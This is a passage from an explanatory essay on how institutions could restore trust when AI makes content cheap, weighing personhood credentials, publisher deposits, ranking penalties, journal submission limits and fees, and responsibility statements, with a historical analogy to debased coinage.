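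The main objection is that a real person can still lie, or paste in whatever a chatbot writes. A credential would have made no difference to Gao, whose customer was human. Credentials could also harm people who don't have them. Adler and colleagues note that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and that others may discount what people say if they choose not to verify themselves. As with unsigned photographs, this suspicion would grow as more people got credentials. Having several issuers would give people a choice and limit each issuer's power, but someone who got a credential from each could open several accounts.

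Some companies are already selling proof of this kind. World issues a digital identity called World ID. Its app is available in more than 150 countries, but people still have to visit a scanner called an Orb to prove they are human (EconoTimes, 2026, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*). *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) reports plans to expand World ID's use on Zoom, Tinder and Docusign. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that in October the company added tools for banks and for checking AI agents. This is evidence of commercial interest, but it doesn't show that fraud has fallen.

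Other approaches avoid body scans. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a study by a different group despite the similar title, compared existing systems. Five were centralised and mostly run by governments. Another had existing members vouch for new ones and charged a fee. Two that relied on cryptographic proofs were still at the trial stage.

### Publishers who answer for their errors

Readers can also judge content by who published it. In his newsletter, the economist Joshua Gans argues that communication used to favour true information because spreading falsehoods widely was too expensive, and that cheap communication removes this obstacle. He expects AI to get past many automatic filters, so people will have to rely on outlets with a reputation to protect. To stop impostors, each outlet could put a signed hash of everything it publishes in a public database, where readers could check it.

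This suits established newspapers, which lose subscribers if they keep making mistakes, but a new publisher needs years to build a reputation.

A deposit could help new publishers prove themselves sooner. In *A Market for Truth to Address False Ads on Social Media*, Van Alstyne (2020) proposed that advertisers back their claims with a deposit. Anyone could challenge a claim by paying a fee to cover an independent check, and the advertiser would lose the deposit if the claim was false. Suppose publishers deposited $1,000 a story, and readers challenged half of all false stories. A careful publisher that gets one story in 100 wrong would lose an average of $5 a story. A careless one that gets half of them wrong would lose $250. The deposit would be a costly signal in Spence's sense, because it would cost the careless publisher much more.

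The example works only if somebody challenges the stories. If readers challenged only one false story in 100, the careless publisher would also lose just $5 a story. Small honest publishers might not have the money for a deposit, although Van Alstyne suggests they could have a claim checked in advance and find an investor to guarantee it.

*Truth warrants* provides some evidence that deposits improve what people share. In its three large studies, social media users shared higher-quality news when they could choose to accept financial responsibility for their posts. But AEI, an American think tank, warns that people would put pressure on whoever judges the claims, and that a polarised public might not believe the verdicts. Deposits are therefore better suited to claims that a document or measurement can settle, such as the price of a product, than to most political arguments.

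### Ranking and paying for content differently

Elizabeth I brought good money back into use partly by reducing the value of the base coins. Advertisers and platforms could do something similar with unreliable content. Suppose advertisers pay one cent a visit and a story draws 60,000 visits. The story earns $600 whether the publisher spent $500 investigating it or $50 making it up, so the honest publisher makes a profit of $100 and the dishonest one makes $550. Advertisers would have to cut the rate for unreliable publishers by three-quarters to make the invented story no more profitable than the investigated one.

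Platforms could also show unreliable publishers to fewer people, which would reduce those publishers' income even if advertising rates stayed the same. Email providers have done this for years by filtering spam. Gans thinks the filters now work well enough, although similar efforts to filter phone calls have been less successful.

The main objection is that this gives power to whoever does the grading. A platform might favour its business partners, and a government might press it to downgrade critics. Grades based on past performance would also hold back newcomers. A platform could reduce these problems by publishing its criteria, letting publishers appeal, and giving new ones a trial period with a limited audience. It should grade publishers on the checking they do rather than on their use of AI, since readers have no reason to avoid an AI translation that a competent editor has checked.

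### Fees and limits on submissions

Academic journals are already testing ways to restrict submissions. The best-known journals select papers through peer review, in which other researchers with limited time assess them. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, reports that submissions to *Organization Science* rose 42% after the launch of ChatGPT, mostly because of papers with a lot of AI-written text. In October 2026, arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two submissions a month. It had received 40,363 papers in September, nearly twice as many as two years earlier.

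A limit makes authors choose. In Lawford's model, an author has M papers, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and may submit only the best K. The average value of the submitted papers is then

1 − (K + 1) ÷ [2(M + 1)]

With a limit of two, this average is 0.70 for an author with four papers and 0.86 for one with ten. Making papers easier to write can therefore improve what reviewers receive, provided that the extra papers are as good on average as the earlier ones and authors know which of theirs are best. There is some support for the second assumption. At one large computer science conference, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did, although at another, authors typically gave their papers a 70% chance of acceptance when the real rate was about 25%.

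A fee can treat authors less equally than a limit on submissions. Suppose each author has eight papers, the journal can review an average of two per author, and half of the authors feel the fee twice as strongly as the others, perhaps because their universities won't pay it. In the model, a fee high enough to reduce submissions to that average excludes the more sensitive half entirely. The others send four papers each, with an average value of 0.75. A limit of two papers per author would let everyone take part and raise the average value to 0.83.

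Submission limits hold back a researcher who has an unusually good year, and people can evade them by submitting under other names unless the journal can verify who they are. *California Management Review* introduced a fee in September 2026 after finding that its limits were not enough.

Submission fees may also just send papers to other journals. Fourie (2026) found in *The Price of Submission* that 113 of 500 economics journals charged for submissions, including 68% of the top 50 but only 2% of the bottom 50. An author who avoids an expensive journal can try a cheaper one, which then has to find reviewers. Total reviewing falls only if authors give up, try fewer journals or choose ones that ask for fewer reviews.

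IJCAI-ECAI 2026, a major AI conference, announced a charge of $100 per paper to support reviewers in its *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025). To make the fee fairer, the organisers exempted papers whose authors appear on no other submission. This protects a researcher with a single paper, but not a student whose supervisor is also an author on five others. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) supports fees because they stop submission from being a free lottery, but acknowledges that even small fees could exclude researchers without funding.

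Refundable deposits cost honest people less. The company that pays $500 for each genuine report of a security flaw could require a $100 deposit, which senders would lose if their report was worthless. A $1 chatbot report would then be worth sending only if it had at least a 17% chance of a reward, which is above the 13% at which the scheme covers its costs. But the company would gain by rejecting good reports and keeping the deposits, so it should give the forfeited money to somebody else.

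Journals might prefer to let AI do more of the checking, but this could backfire, according to *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026). Waiting times can still rise if easier writing increases submissions faster than AI saves reviewers' time, especially submissions of mediocre papers with no technical errors for a program to catch.

### Human-made work or human responsibility

Lowndes and Locke disagreed about whether to keep the old amount of silver in a shilling or accept less so that there would be more coins. Institutions face a similar choice about whether to insist that people do the work themselves or accept AI-assisted work if a named person takes responsibility for it.

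Locke thought a coin's value lay in its silver, and *Newton and the Mint* adds that Locke considered copper coins and paper money fraudulent. Someone who applied this view to writing would call a machine-written report fake, however accurate it was. That standard is clear but much harder to enforce than Locke's, because nobody can measure how much of a paragraph's thinking came from a person. A ban on AI would mostly catch people who admitted using it. It would also hurt people who need help writing because of a disability or because they are working in a second language.

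It is easier to verify that someone has taken responsibility for a text. Fourie states that AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI helped collect the data, derive the results and draft the paper on journal fees, but that he reviewed every claim and remains responsible for all errors. Readers know whom to blame if a figure is wrong, and his reputation gives him a reason to check. The EU's exemption for public-interest text is based on a similar idea, since it requires somebody to have reviewed the text and taken legal responsibility for it. The later history of money also supports this idea, since banknotes contain no silver but work well when people can rely on the issuer.

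People may sign a statement of responsibility without reading what they sign. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026) observes that "a pass mark everyone can obtain separates no one". The statement would soon become worthless if every author added one and nobody was penalized for a false one. False statements need a penalty, such as a lost deposit, a published correction or a ban on further submissions.

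For most reports, articles and product descriptions, responsibility is a better standard than human authorship, because readers care mainly about whether the content is right. Human authorship matters more when the purpose is to find out what a person knows or can do. A university testing students' writing should require them to do it themselves and should supervise the test.

### Who would lose and how to protect them

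Honest people without signing devices would be at a disadvantage. The World Privacy Forum reports that one camera maker planned to offer signing only to selected media organisations, which would also need a separate licence. A researcher who tested signed records while observing an election said that pictures with certificates from outside the approved list would carry an "unknown" warning and cause distrust. Institutions could protect people by accepting other evidence, such as the original file, more pictures of the same scene or a statement from someone who was there. They should also say clearly that a missing record is not evidence of forgery. Young and colleagues call for research into ways of displaying results that would not discredit genuine pictures that lack records.

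Witnesses who need to stay anonymous would also be at a disadvantage if they had no trusted newsroom to sign for them. Microsoft has published an open-source prototype that would let people verify a signature without learning who made it. Witnesses would also need tools to blur identifying details in a picture without invalidating its signed record.

Archives hold millions of photographs and recordings from before signing existed. If the public came to expect a signature on everything, these would look doubtful, and people who wanted to deny a historical event could exploit that. Signing the collections now would make later changes detectable, but archives should also keep negatives, catalogues and letters that show where the items came from. Small archives may not be able to afford this. National libraries could sign for them, with money from governments or from AI companies, whose products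 have made old pictures easier to fake.

New publishers and workers would suffer wherever reputation replaced other evidence. Paid trials and small refundable deposits would give them a way to start.

### Which channels could change first

News agencies are in the best position to adopt signed records. An agency can choose the standard, supply its photographers with cameras, set the date and pay for the change, and its customers already pay for reliable pictures. It can also quickly get nearly all its pictures signed, which makes a missing signature much more informative. Suppose 99% of an agency's genuine pictures carry its signature, and 1% of all pictures that claim to come from it are unsigned fakes. About half of the unsigned pictures are then fake, so an editor who receives one would have good reason to phone the agency. Freelance photographs and footage from the public would still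 need the slower checks that agencies do now.

Employers can replace cover letters with short paid tests without new technology, though the cost makes this more practical for some jobs than others. Paying five finalists $100 each is reasonable when hiring someone for several years, but the average winning bid for a coding job on Freelancer.com was $108. Employers there might instead pay one applicant for a small first part of the job before agreeing to the rest.

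Courts already test evidence and can punish people who lie about it. They could ask for the original file and the device that recorded it whenever someone disputes a video. This would also make it harder to dismiss a genuine recording as fake without giving a reason. But experts are expensive, and a person who can't afford one may be unable to defend a real video or expose a false one. Courts could appoint a neutral expert and make the side that loses the dispute pay.

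Open social media will probably change last, because anyone can post there and neither readers nor platforms usually lose money when a fake spreads. Platforms could still preserve signed records and limit how many accounts each person has, but most readers don't check such records.
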